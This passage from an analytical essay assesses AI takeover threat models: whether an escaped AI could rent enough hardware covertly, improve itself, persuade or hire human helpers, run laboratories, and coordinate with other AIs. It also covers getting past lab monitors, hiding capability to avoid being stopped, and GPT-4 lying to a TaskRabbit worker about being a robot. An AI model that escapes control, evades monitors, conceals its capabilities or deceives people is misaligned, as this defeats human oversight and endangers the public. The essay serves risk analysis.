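The amount of hardware needed puts some limit on secrecy. Suppose a system on sixteen processors earned twice what it spent and used all of it to rent more, doubling in size every month. After five months it would have about 500 processors, which an ordinary start-up might rent. After fifteen it would have more than 500,000, nearly a third of the computing power that Epoch AI attributed to OpenAI in 2025. No cloud company could supply that many without asking who the customer was. Well before the fifteenth month, the system would therefore need a respectable company to act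 as its front, or it would have to stop growing and use what it had for something other than more copies of itself.

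## Whether it could make itself more intelligent

A system that had stopped adding copies could use its processors to try to become more intelligent. Bostrom's argument relied most on this ability, because he expected a system to use it to gain the other five superpowers. He also remarked in 2014 that AI research requires only a personal computer (p. 84). If that were still true, an escaped system on two rented servers would already have all the equipment it needed for that research.

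The remark was reasonable at the time. In 2012 researchers in Toronto had trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current boom in AI, on two graphics cards made for computer games. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the computing used to train notable models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010. The largest training run of 2026 would use about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP if past growth had continued. A home computer performing 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second would need about 300,000 years for the same work.

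Suppose instead that a company uses H100 processors, each doing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per second and drawing 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. The run would use 100,000 of them for about 290 days. It would consume about a terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly what 90,000 American homes use in a year, and cost $1.4 billion at $2 an hour per processor.

Bostrom was writing about research, which need not include training a model of this size. But research now takes a great deal of computing too. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and 10% for the final training runs of the models it released. A very intelligent program on a home computer could still have ideas, but it could test very few of them.

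### Four ways to improve

The largest gains usually come from a new training run, which produces a new set of weights. The new model may not share the old one's goals, so a system trying to protect its goals would be taking a risk by training it.

Fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on a small amount of extra data, is much cheaper than training a new one. It can, for example, make a model better at finding security flaws. Developers can also improve the software around the model without changing its weights, by giving it tools, better instructions, a way to store notes, or a program that generates several answers and picks the best. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements made after the main training triple efficiency each year.

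Finally, a system can run more copies of itself or let each copy work longer. The table shows what hardware each method needs and whether a system could use that method from each starting position.

| Method | Hardware needed | Sealed system | Online system | Entrusted system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier training run | About 100,000 processors for most of a year | Only if its operators carry out the run | No | Yes, if its owners approve the run |
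| Fine-tuning | One processor to a few dozen, depending on the model | Only if its operators let it change its weights | Yes, if it has a copy of its weights | Yes, with permission |
| Better software around the model | Little more than the model needs to run, plus computing for tests | Yes, if it can write and run programs | Yes | Yes |
| More copies or running time | In proportion to the extra work | Up to the limit of its computer | As much as it can rent or steal | As much as its owners provide |

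An online system could therefore improve itself, but mainly by the methods that take fewer resources. How far extra copies could substitute for a better model is uncertain. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score, and figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that one extra point is worth 16% to 35% more copies. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If that rate compounds with each point, roughly 11 to 120 copies of the older model could do the research of one copy of the newer one.

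In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to treating the quantity and quality of researchers as interchangeable. The usual economic model of research implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and Bostrom had similar doubts.

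### Acceleration from software alone

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) considered what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the supply of computing stayed fixed. Better software would let the same processors do more research, which would lead to still better software. They called a runaway version of this process a software intelligence explosion. It matters for a system with limited hardware because the system could keep improving without buying more processors.

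Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Economists measure this with the return to software research, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If the return is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, and if it is below 1, each takes longer.

A simple model shows how sensitive the result is. Let I be the system's efficiency, Q the total research done so far and s the return to research. Research happens at a rate proportional to efficiency, so:

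dQ/dt = I

I = Q<sup>s</sup>

Suppose the first doubling of Q takes a year. If s is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the tenth takes about 17 hours. If s is 1.07, the tenth takes almost eight months. If s is 0.8, the tenth takes about three and a half years.

Combining the two equations gives dI/dt = sI<sup>2 − 1/s</sup>. When s is 1, growth is exponential, as Bostrom described for constant difficulty. In his faster illustration, where difficulty falls as 1/I, the exponent approaches 2 as the system outgrows outside help, but no finite value of s gives an exponent of 2.

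Tadepalli collected published estimates of the return. Eth and Davidson put it between 1 and 4. Central estimates by others were 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Most of the ranges around these figures include values below 1, so the historical record does not show whether progress would speed up or fade. A speed-up also could not continue forever, and the model in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes the distance between present software and the best possible software.

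### Whether labour can replace experiments

Eth and Davidson's scenario also works only if extra thinking can make up for a fixed supply of computing power for experiments. A larger or cleverer research staff might do this by designing tests more carefully and running only the most informative ones. Sceptics reply that researchers eventually have to try an idea on a large model to find out whether it works.

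Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing, which is above 1 if the two are substitutes and below 1 if they are complements. (A value of 1 corresponds to r = 0 in the earlier formula for ability and resources.) If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed supply of computing caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An intelligence explosion could then happen only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that human researchers could have set it off without AI. Whitfill and Wu thought this fairly implausible.

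They gathered 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so they could measure how far the companies shifted towards it. Their first model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means labour and computing are strong substitutes.

The second model used the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its best AI model, instead of its total research computing. A company with ten times as much research computing can run no more of these experiments if its best AI model also takes ten times as much computing to train. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

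The data are too weak to choose between the models. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The second model therefore has the same training figure on both sides of its equation, which accounts for part of its very close fit. The assumption also seems inconsistent with Epoch AI's estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing went to experiments that year, although the two figures may not be measures of the same thing. The first result is also sensitive to how the price of computing is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, their estimate fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

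The answer probably depends on how well results from small experiments carry over to large models. This matters to an escaped system because sixteen H100s running for a month could do only about one sixty-thousandth of the work of the 2026 training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found the efficiency of the main stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many recent discoveries may therefore be of little use to anyone without a huge number of processors. The difference may also reflect that companies had little reason to look for improvements for small models.

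### How close the feedback is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI is already improving AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing. They reduced the question to the product of three numbers:

- The return to software research. They set this at 1, because training efficiency and the resources companies put into research had each roughly tripled every year.
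- The gain in capability from better software. A 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the Capabilities Index.
- The gain in research productivity from each extra point, which nobody has measured directly.

Progress sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so each extra point has to make research at least 15% more productive. The best available evidence is a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, for an average of about 9% a point. An average of 15% would have required roughly an elevenfold gain. They thought the engineers' figure was very likely too high, so the true average may be even lower. But they also thought the effect of each point was growing, and did not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration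 in the near future.

The threshold is uncertain. The table repeats the calculation with other estimates of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues list, keeping their remaining numbers the same.

| Efficiency gain each year | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Main training stage, small models | 0.37 | 42% |
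| 2.5-fold | Main training stage, frontier-sized models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Main training stage, the figure they used | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | The whole development process | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | The whole development process, highest estimate | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a 9% gain would be enough. But research inputs may be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in inputs would lower the return and raise the threshold again.

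Efficiency is also the main uncertainty in Tadepalli's newer calculation, which separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) from efficiency (the amount of research that a unit of computing does on those tasks). Both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of computing is spread over more tasks, so each gets less.

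To measure capability, Tadepalli used METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI can complete had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimated that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. Excluding progress from more computing, the return for capability was 3.45, well above the required 1. The return for efficiency was 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

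Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges in published evidence. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them, although Tadepalli warned against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the combinations. The calculation uses 96 test tasks to represent how work is divided in a real laboratory. It also leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments, so it will make an explosion look more likely than it is if Whitfill and Wu's second model is right.

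An acceleration might also fail to produce the other superpowers. Cunningham and colleagues thought that AI was more likely to improve rapidly at work with easily checked results, such as programming and mathematics, than at everything people find useful. A program can measure within hours whether a change makes training faster, but it can't check a ten-year strategy or a delicate negotiation this way. A system could therefore become very good at designing AI without getting much better at dealing with people, as in the earlier equations with b close to zero.

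Improvement in AI design could come in short bursts. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process free would double overall efficiency, but progress would then stall until someone improved the other.

### AI-led research inside the laboratories

Anthropic has published the most detailed measure of AI's current share of AI research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company rated its own work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to AI working without people. At the second-highest level, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It did not work fully autonomously in any area the company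 measured.

Anthropic sorted its work into 378 categories and weighted them by staff time, but Tadepalli notes that it published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check its ratings in detail. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* gives a public list of more than sixty research tasks with a rating for each.

Research also does not go 26% faster when AI leads 26% of the work. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about a third faster, but in practice people still have to supervise the AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June 2026 because Claude was producing so much of it.

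Other measures show AI getting better at research itself. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. In a comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's researchers 64% of the time. In developers' own tests, however, models still often failed at complicated debugging.

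All of this happened inside companies that supply the processors, data and staff. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. They can test their ideas on the company's hardware, which an escaped copy could not do. Customers' payments for a commercial system also help buy more processors for its successors.

These resources come with supervision. An automated monitor checks every action by Anthropic's agents before it takes effect, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions it examined. Another program reviews records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, but only about 50 reach a person. A system entrusted with these resources that wanted to change its successor's training, as Sable did, would have to get past both programs or make the change look like ordinary work.

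Laboratories may run short of resources too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before electricity and other limits stopped them. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic considers a slowdown from energy and chip shortages possible but unlikely, because it sees no sign of progress levelling off.

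### Falling costs

The hardware requirement is falling quickly, which counts against the view that hardware will keep self-improvement inside the laboratories. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens when OpenAI released it in late 2022. By early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop. Some of this drop came from cheaper and faster processors. Excluding that part, Tadepalli's preferred estimate is that the computing needed to run a model of fixed ability falls more than threefold a year.

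The computing needed to train a model to a given ability has fallen at a similar rate, threefold a year. If that continues, matching a model that takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train in 2026 will take only 10<sup>24</sup> a little over six years later. Five hundred H100s could do that much computing in about two months, for $1.4 million at $2 per GPU-hour. An escaped system could use whatever improvements the laboratories had published by then, so it would not have to discover them itself.

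Laboratories would keep scaling up their training runs during those six years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* projects that the effective computing power used for training, which counts both extra hardware and better software, will grow about fivefold a year over the next decade, more slowly than in the recent past. By the time 500 processors could reproduce the best model of 2026, the largest training runs would use about 25,000 times as much effective computing power as in 2026.

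An escaped system would therefore find it very hard to catch up with the leaders, but it might not need to if AI can take over its own research once it reaches some fixed level of ability. Falling costs would eventually let a system on a modest cluster reach that level. Laboratories with hundreds of thousands of processors should reach it years earlier, so the first system to improve itself without human help would very probably be working inside one of them.

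## Whether it could recruit people and act in the physical world

However intelligent an AI became, it would need people or machines to act outside the processors it runs on. Bostrom expected it to recruit people through social manipulation and to build its own equipment through technology research. Researchers have tested parts of both abilities by measuring how well AI models change people's minds and how much an AI's instructions help beginners in a biology laboratory.

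### Arguing against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants recruited online. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral, and the researchers measured persuasion as the shift in opinion compared with that group.

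The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to world champion debaters. One group was selected through a four-round persuasion tournament that 1,154 people entered. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

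| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. No individual persuader in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI average.

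Forty-three debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their results improved by only about one point, which could have been chance.

The AI lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters when the researchers held it to human length and speed. Without those limits, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. The limits also cut its checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

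The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from producing a lot of material quickly, with no sign of the deeper understanding of people that Bostrom's social manipulation superpower requires. But speed is easy to replicate, and a system with enough processors could hold thousands of these conversations at once. The result also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that humans are already close to the limit of persuasive ability. However, they were writing about persuading people to act against their own interests, and people can change their opinion about British policy without giving anything up.

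In the fourth experiment, which involved real money, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. Most of the difference came from donors giving more, since the share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI.

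In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. When the donors received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

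### From a donation to a helper

An accomplice in a takeover would have to do much more than agree. They might have to obey a hostile AI for months at their own expense, while risking prison and facing questions from family. The participants, by contrast, risked nothing, had no secret to keep, and heard nobody argue the other side. The donors gave away part of a bonus they had just received.

Because the effects faded, a system would probably have to keep persuading its helpers. It could assign a copy of itself to each one, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. They also caution that an AI that is more persuasive than strangers may not be more persuasive than people the listener already trusts. A recruit's friends and relatives might therefore talk the recruit out of helping.

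People can also help carry out a plan without being persuaded to support it, as a courier can deliver a parcel without knowing what is in it. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), an article by the Existential Risk Observatory, suggests that an AI could rob banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people for whatever it needed. The AI would not need their loyalty if each job looked harmless. This approach stops working when a job no longer looks harmless, and workers who do not know the purpose of their task cannot use their judgement when something goes wrong.

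Approaching ten million people to find a hundred willing accomplices would also attract attention. If one person in 1,000 reported the request, there would be 10,000 reports. A careful system would start with innocent requests and go further only with people who seemed receptive, which would reduce reports but slow recruitment. It would also need working accounts on the platforms where people talk, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect those platforms to tighten identity checks as AI improves.

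AI systems have directed people in a few real cases. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, testers checked whether it could get help from workers on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. A researcher operated the website for the model, which asked a worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

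In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. The model chose stock and set prices, and staff at Andon Labs, a partner company, filled the shelves at its request because they had agreed to. But customers talked the model into discounts, and it sold goods at a loss. An AI that recruits people has to avoid being manipulated by them, and a helper who realised what the system was trying to do would have a strong bargaining position.

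These cases show that people will do small physical jobs for a program, but in none of them did anyone take a serious risk for one. An entrusted system may never have to ask people to take such risks, since it can use its owners' staff.

### Directing a beginner's hands

A system that can only send instructions depends on people to carry them out and report the results. To develop a new technology, it has to suggest an experiment, wait while someone obtains the materials and runs it, and then rely on that person's description of what happened. If the experiment fails, the design may be wrong, or the person may have made a mistake without noticing it. Better reasoning can narrow down the possible causes, but it can't supply observations that nobody made.

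Practical skill adds to the difficulty. An experienced technician can often see that a sample looks unhealthy before any measurement shows it, but may struggle to describe the signs.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much instructions from AI help people without such skills. They gave 153 beginners, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

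Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the sequence. The AI group did somewhat better at keeping cells alive, with 69% succeeding against 55%, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through most of the procedures, even when they did not finish.

In an analysis done after the trial, the researchers combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the evidence is compatible with a small disadvantage, no effect, or a large benefit. Far fewer people finished than the researchers had planned for, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI gave no help.

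The trial also used models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 series. GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the trial ended. These models often recommended the wrong materials, and later models may do so less often. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and everything in it, which a hostile AI's helper would have to obtain without raising suspicion.

Participants with AI became less confident in its usefulness over the weeks, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hand movements are easier to copy from a video than from text. Two in five people in the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, and those who used the models more did not do better. An AI directing a helper could require photographs and check every step, so a beginner might do better under its direction than these participants did with their chatbots.

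An AI system could also look for a trained technician, who would be far more useful than a beginner. At a success rate of 5.2%, it would need about thirteen beginners for an even chance that at least one would finish, and thirteen strangers learning laboratory work for eight weeks would be difficult to hide. But trained technicians are also the people most likely to recognise a dangerous request, so needing a skilled helper makes the persuasion harder. The single obedient accomplice in Bostrom's scenario would therefore have to be unusually skilled and obedient.

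### Laboratories without a technician

Robots could do physical work that would otherwise require skilled people. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Nate Soares suggesting that a self-improving program might start making its own life forms in an autonomous biological laboratory. It also quotes Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who finds it easy to imagine a much smarter AI tricking a person into doing the work instead, since many scientists already ask AI which experiments to run.

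Laboratories of this kind exist, but each handles a narrow range of tasks. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their A-Lab, in which robots mix and heat powders to make inorganic materials, had produced 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Software planned the recipes and adjusted them after failures. Other chemists who re-examined the results argued that the A-Lab had not made any new materials, partly because its software had misread the measurements. The robots did the physical work well enough, but the software did not reliably identify what they had made.

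In February 2026 OpenAI described a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks that connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. The model designed about 36,000 small reactions over several rounds, using the results of each round to plan the next. It lowered the cost of making a test protein by 40%. Technicians still handled ingredients and helped to improve the procedure. With suitable equipment, an AI can now run thousands of experiments without a person doing each one, which is more than any beginner following instructions could do.

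To use someone else's automated laboratory, however, an online AI system would need an account, money and an order that did not worry the operator, who would have a record of every request. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also trained in microbiology, told Scripps News that biological construction is like building with Lego without the instructions, where one misplaced piece can make the whole thing collapse. Thousands of cheap trials help to find the right sequence, but only if the laboratory's robots can already perform the steps and its instruments can detect success.

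Entrusted systems have an easier route, because a company that wants faster research has a strong reason to give its AI better equipment. This could gradually remove the limits that the trial revealed. The AI would then owe its ability to act physically to its owners rather than to its own ingenuity.

### RAND's three cases

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied how an AI with access to physical systems might kill everyone. Its report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the climate. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it.

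They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. They could not rule out extinction by disease, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, so an AI would also have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The climate case came closest to refuting the hypothesis, because certain industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. An AI would have to get enormous quantities of these gases manufactured without inspectors noticing, though the amount would still be less than the world's yearly output of plastic.

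The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed. The table compares these with what an AI would need for a decisive strategic advantage, which doesn't require anyone's extinction.

| What RAND thought extinction would require | Whether domination requires it |
|---|---|
| An objective of causing extinction | No, since wanting control for any reason would do |
| Control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants | Yes, directly or through the people who run them |
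| The ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions | Yes, at least until it was too strong to stop |
| The ability to operate without human maintainers | No, as long as people went on maintaining it |

The Existential Risk Observatory based its reply on this difference. It pointed out that conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and a country of nine million surrendered. The article argued that once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked to do whatever else it wanted, so the bar for a catastrophe is much lower than the one RAND set.

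RAND's result is weak evidence against a takeover. But Rotterdam also shows how much an attacker may need. Germany had an army inside the Netherlands and had threatened to bomb Utrecht next. After the surrender, it had soldiers, officials and police to run the country. An AI that frightened people from a distance would have far fewer means of enforcing its orders, unless it already commanded machines or people on the ground.

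The reply also objected that a superintelligence need not limit itself to three methods chosen by people much less intelligent than it. By contrast, *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports Vermeer's view that forecasts of extinction are "better understood as prophecies" because they rest on assumptions that nobody can test. The columnist concluded that all three cases need human action, so people should worry about the humans behind AI. This goes further than RAND did. According to *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025), RAND said that an AI spreading disease would need either human help or generally capable robots.

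### Who keeps the machines running

RAND's fourth requirement is the hardest to meet with present technology. According to the report, as quoted in The Sociable, the infrastructure an AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" if enough people died. Power stations need fuel and repairs, and data centres need cooling and replacement parts. If one processor in ten failed each year and nobody made new ones, an AI would have about a third of its processors left after ten years, though it would probably lose its electricity long before then.

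To replace that labour, robots would have to mine and refine materials, make chips, build more robots and repair all the machines involved. Advanced chips come from a small number of very complex factories with suppliers in many countries. An AI that ran all of this without people would have to solve practical problems like those in Hong and colleagues' laboratory across thousands of trades.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a model from bargaining theory to show what this dependence is worth to people. An AI and humanity divide one unit of resources, and people receive a share x. The AI's capability, κ, is the output it gets from each unit of resources when people keep working. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of that output it could still produce without them. If the AI cares nothing for people, its output is:

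κ(1 − x) if it leaves people the share x, which must be enough to keep them working

κθ if it takes everything and people contribute nothing

The AI does better in peace whenever 1 − x, the share of resources it keeps after leaving x to people, is greater than θ, the fraction of its output it could produce without them. If it could produce only 30% as much without people, it would be willing to leave them up to 70% of the resources. If it could produce 95% as much, it would leave them no more than 5%. Capability scales the payoffs from peace and conflict equally, so a system a hundred times as capable would have no more reason to fight if it were still equally dependent on people.

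People can add to their leverage by making conflict more destructive. Suppose an AI has 85% independence, meaning that without people it could produce 85% of what it could with all the resources and people's help. If taking everything led to a conflict that destroyed a tenth of that maximum, the AI would end up with 75%. It would do better by peacefully leaving people a fifth of the resources, which would give it 80%. Without the damage, it would end up with 85% and gain by taking everything.

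Even if an AI depends on human workers, they may not live well or freely. Mohseni asks when a bargain could benefit both sides, judging people's gains against their position before AI. In the paper's main example, AI makes each unit of resources ten times as useful to people, so they need only a tenth of the total to be as well off as before. Exchange can then benefit both sides until the AI is 90% independent, provided that a tenth is also enough to sustain the workforce. But an AI with most of the bargaining power would offer people only what kept them working or what they could get by refusing, whichever was better for them. That could be less than they had before. An AI could therefore have a decisive strategic advantage over people whose work it still needed.

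The protection also depends on how easily the AI could replace its suppliers. If several groups could supply the same labour, the AI could play them off against each other until each received no more than it would get without an agreement. Only a group that controlled something irreplaceable, or a union of all the suppliers, could hold out for more. Electricity workers in one country might have little leverage if the AI could move its work to another, but the staff of the only factory making a particular chip might have a great deal.

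Mohseni's argument that this leverage will disappear relies on several assumptions that the model does not prove:

- An AI becomes more independent of people as its capability grows.
- The cost that people can impose on it shrinks relative to what it can produce.
- Its bargaining power grows.
- A failed bargain costs people more as the AI becomes more capable.

Under these conditions, people stay as well off as before in the long run only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni adds that it must care almost perfectly if its goals are insatiable, meaning that more capability always makes extra resources more valuable to it than to people. An AI with modest goals might need to care much less. Mohseni also accepts the writer Matthew Barnett's objection that an AI that could get everything it wanted without taking anything from people would have little reason to harm them. The conclusion that people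 would be worse off holds only if the AI wants the same land, energy or materials as they do.

The first assumption matters most for a system that starts as software, and the laboratory evidence gives some reason to doubt that it will hold at every stage. Models that answered expert biology questions well barely helped beginners complete laboratory work. A system might likewise become very good at mathematics and programming while still relying on people to replace a broken pump. Mohseni's historical examples suggest, however, that such dependence can end abruptly. American farms needed horses and mules for centuries, but most of these animals were gone within a few decades of the arrival of tractors and motor vehicles.

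If people expected an AI to leave them worse off once it no longer needed them, they would have a reason to stop its development while they still could. An AI that wanted to continue would therefore have a reason to hide how capable it was. In Mohseni's model, friendly systems have this reason as well as hostile ones, so concealment would not show whether a system was hostile. A hostile system that understood its dependence on people would also have a reason to stay useful and to encourage its owners to build the robots.

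## How rivals and defenders change the threshold

An AI that gathered resources in secret might have to overcome other AIs as well as people. Bostrom left other AIs out of his takeover scenario by assuming a system without peers. But in 2026 several companies sell models of similar ability, which banks, security firms and governments can use for protection. This protection raises the threshold for a decisive strategic advantage, but it falls again if the defenders' AIs join the attack.

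### One AI or several

In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out that a group of AIs could take control of the world from people even if no single AI was strong enough to do so alone. He used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean, roughly, the ability to kill or disempower all humans, and distinguished four types. The last column of the table shows what each type implies for starting resources.

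| Type of advantage | What would be enough for a takeover | What each AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries, without help from any other AI | Enough to outgrow everyone else, including other people's AIs |
| Coordination | Several AIs try together, and are able to coordinate | A share of the total, and a way to communicate |
| Short-term correlation | Several AIs seek power at about the same time, without coordinating | Control of something people need |
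| Long-term correlation | Several AIs seek power over a longer period, without coordinating | Control that people cannot win back before the next attempt |

An AI acting alone depends most on its starting position, because it has to multiply its resources while better-equipped opponents look for it. AIs that coordinate can combine the resources that different owners have entrusted to them. If one manages a cloud company's servers and another approves a bank's payments, together they have computers and money without either needing exceptional cognitive ability.

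AIs that merely act alike do not have to pool their resources for people to lose control. In Carlsmith's example, one AI escapes from its developer and copies itself across server farms in one country. Another later does the same elsewhere, perhaps without knowing about the first escape. People could lose control if this happened often enough and they failed to contain it. They would have much more time to recover if the escapes were six months apart than if they were a few days apart. The important quantity here is the total that people have handed to AI systems, however little each one holds.

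AIs that took power without coordinating would not have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, because none of them would dominate the world. They might fight one another. People would still have lost power, but not to any single agent, much as in Christiano's gradual scenario.

### Pulling ahead in a slow takeoff

Bostrom expected several projects to develop side by side if the takeoff was slow. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one might pull ahead anyway. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's forecast that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still saw at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world.

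Kokotajlo first considered how large a lead would be needed. In chess ratings, a 400-point advantage gives a player about a 90% chance of winning. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country had a similar advantage over the entire world of thirty years before. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. He also imagined the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910. If progress became 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be worth as much as thirty years were then, and if it became 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be. He described this as an argument by analogy and said he was not a historian.

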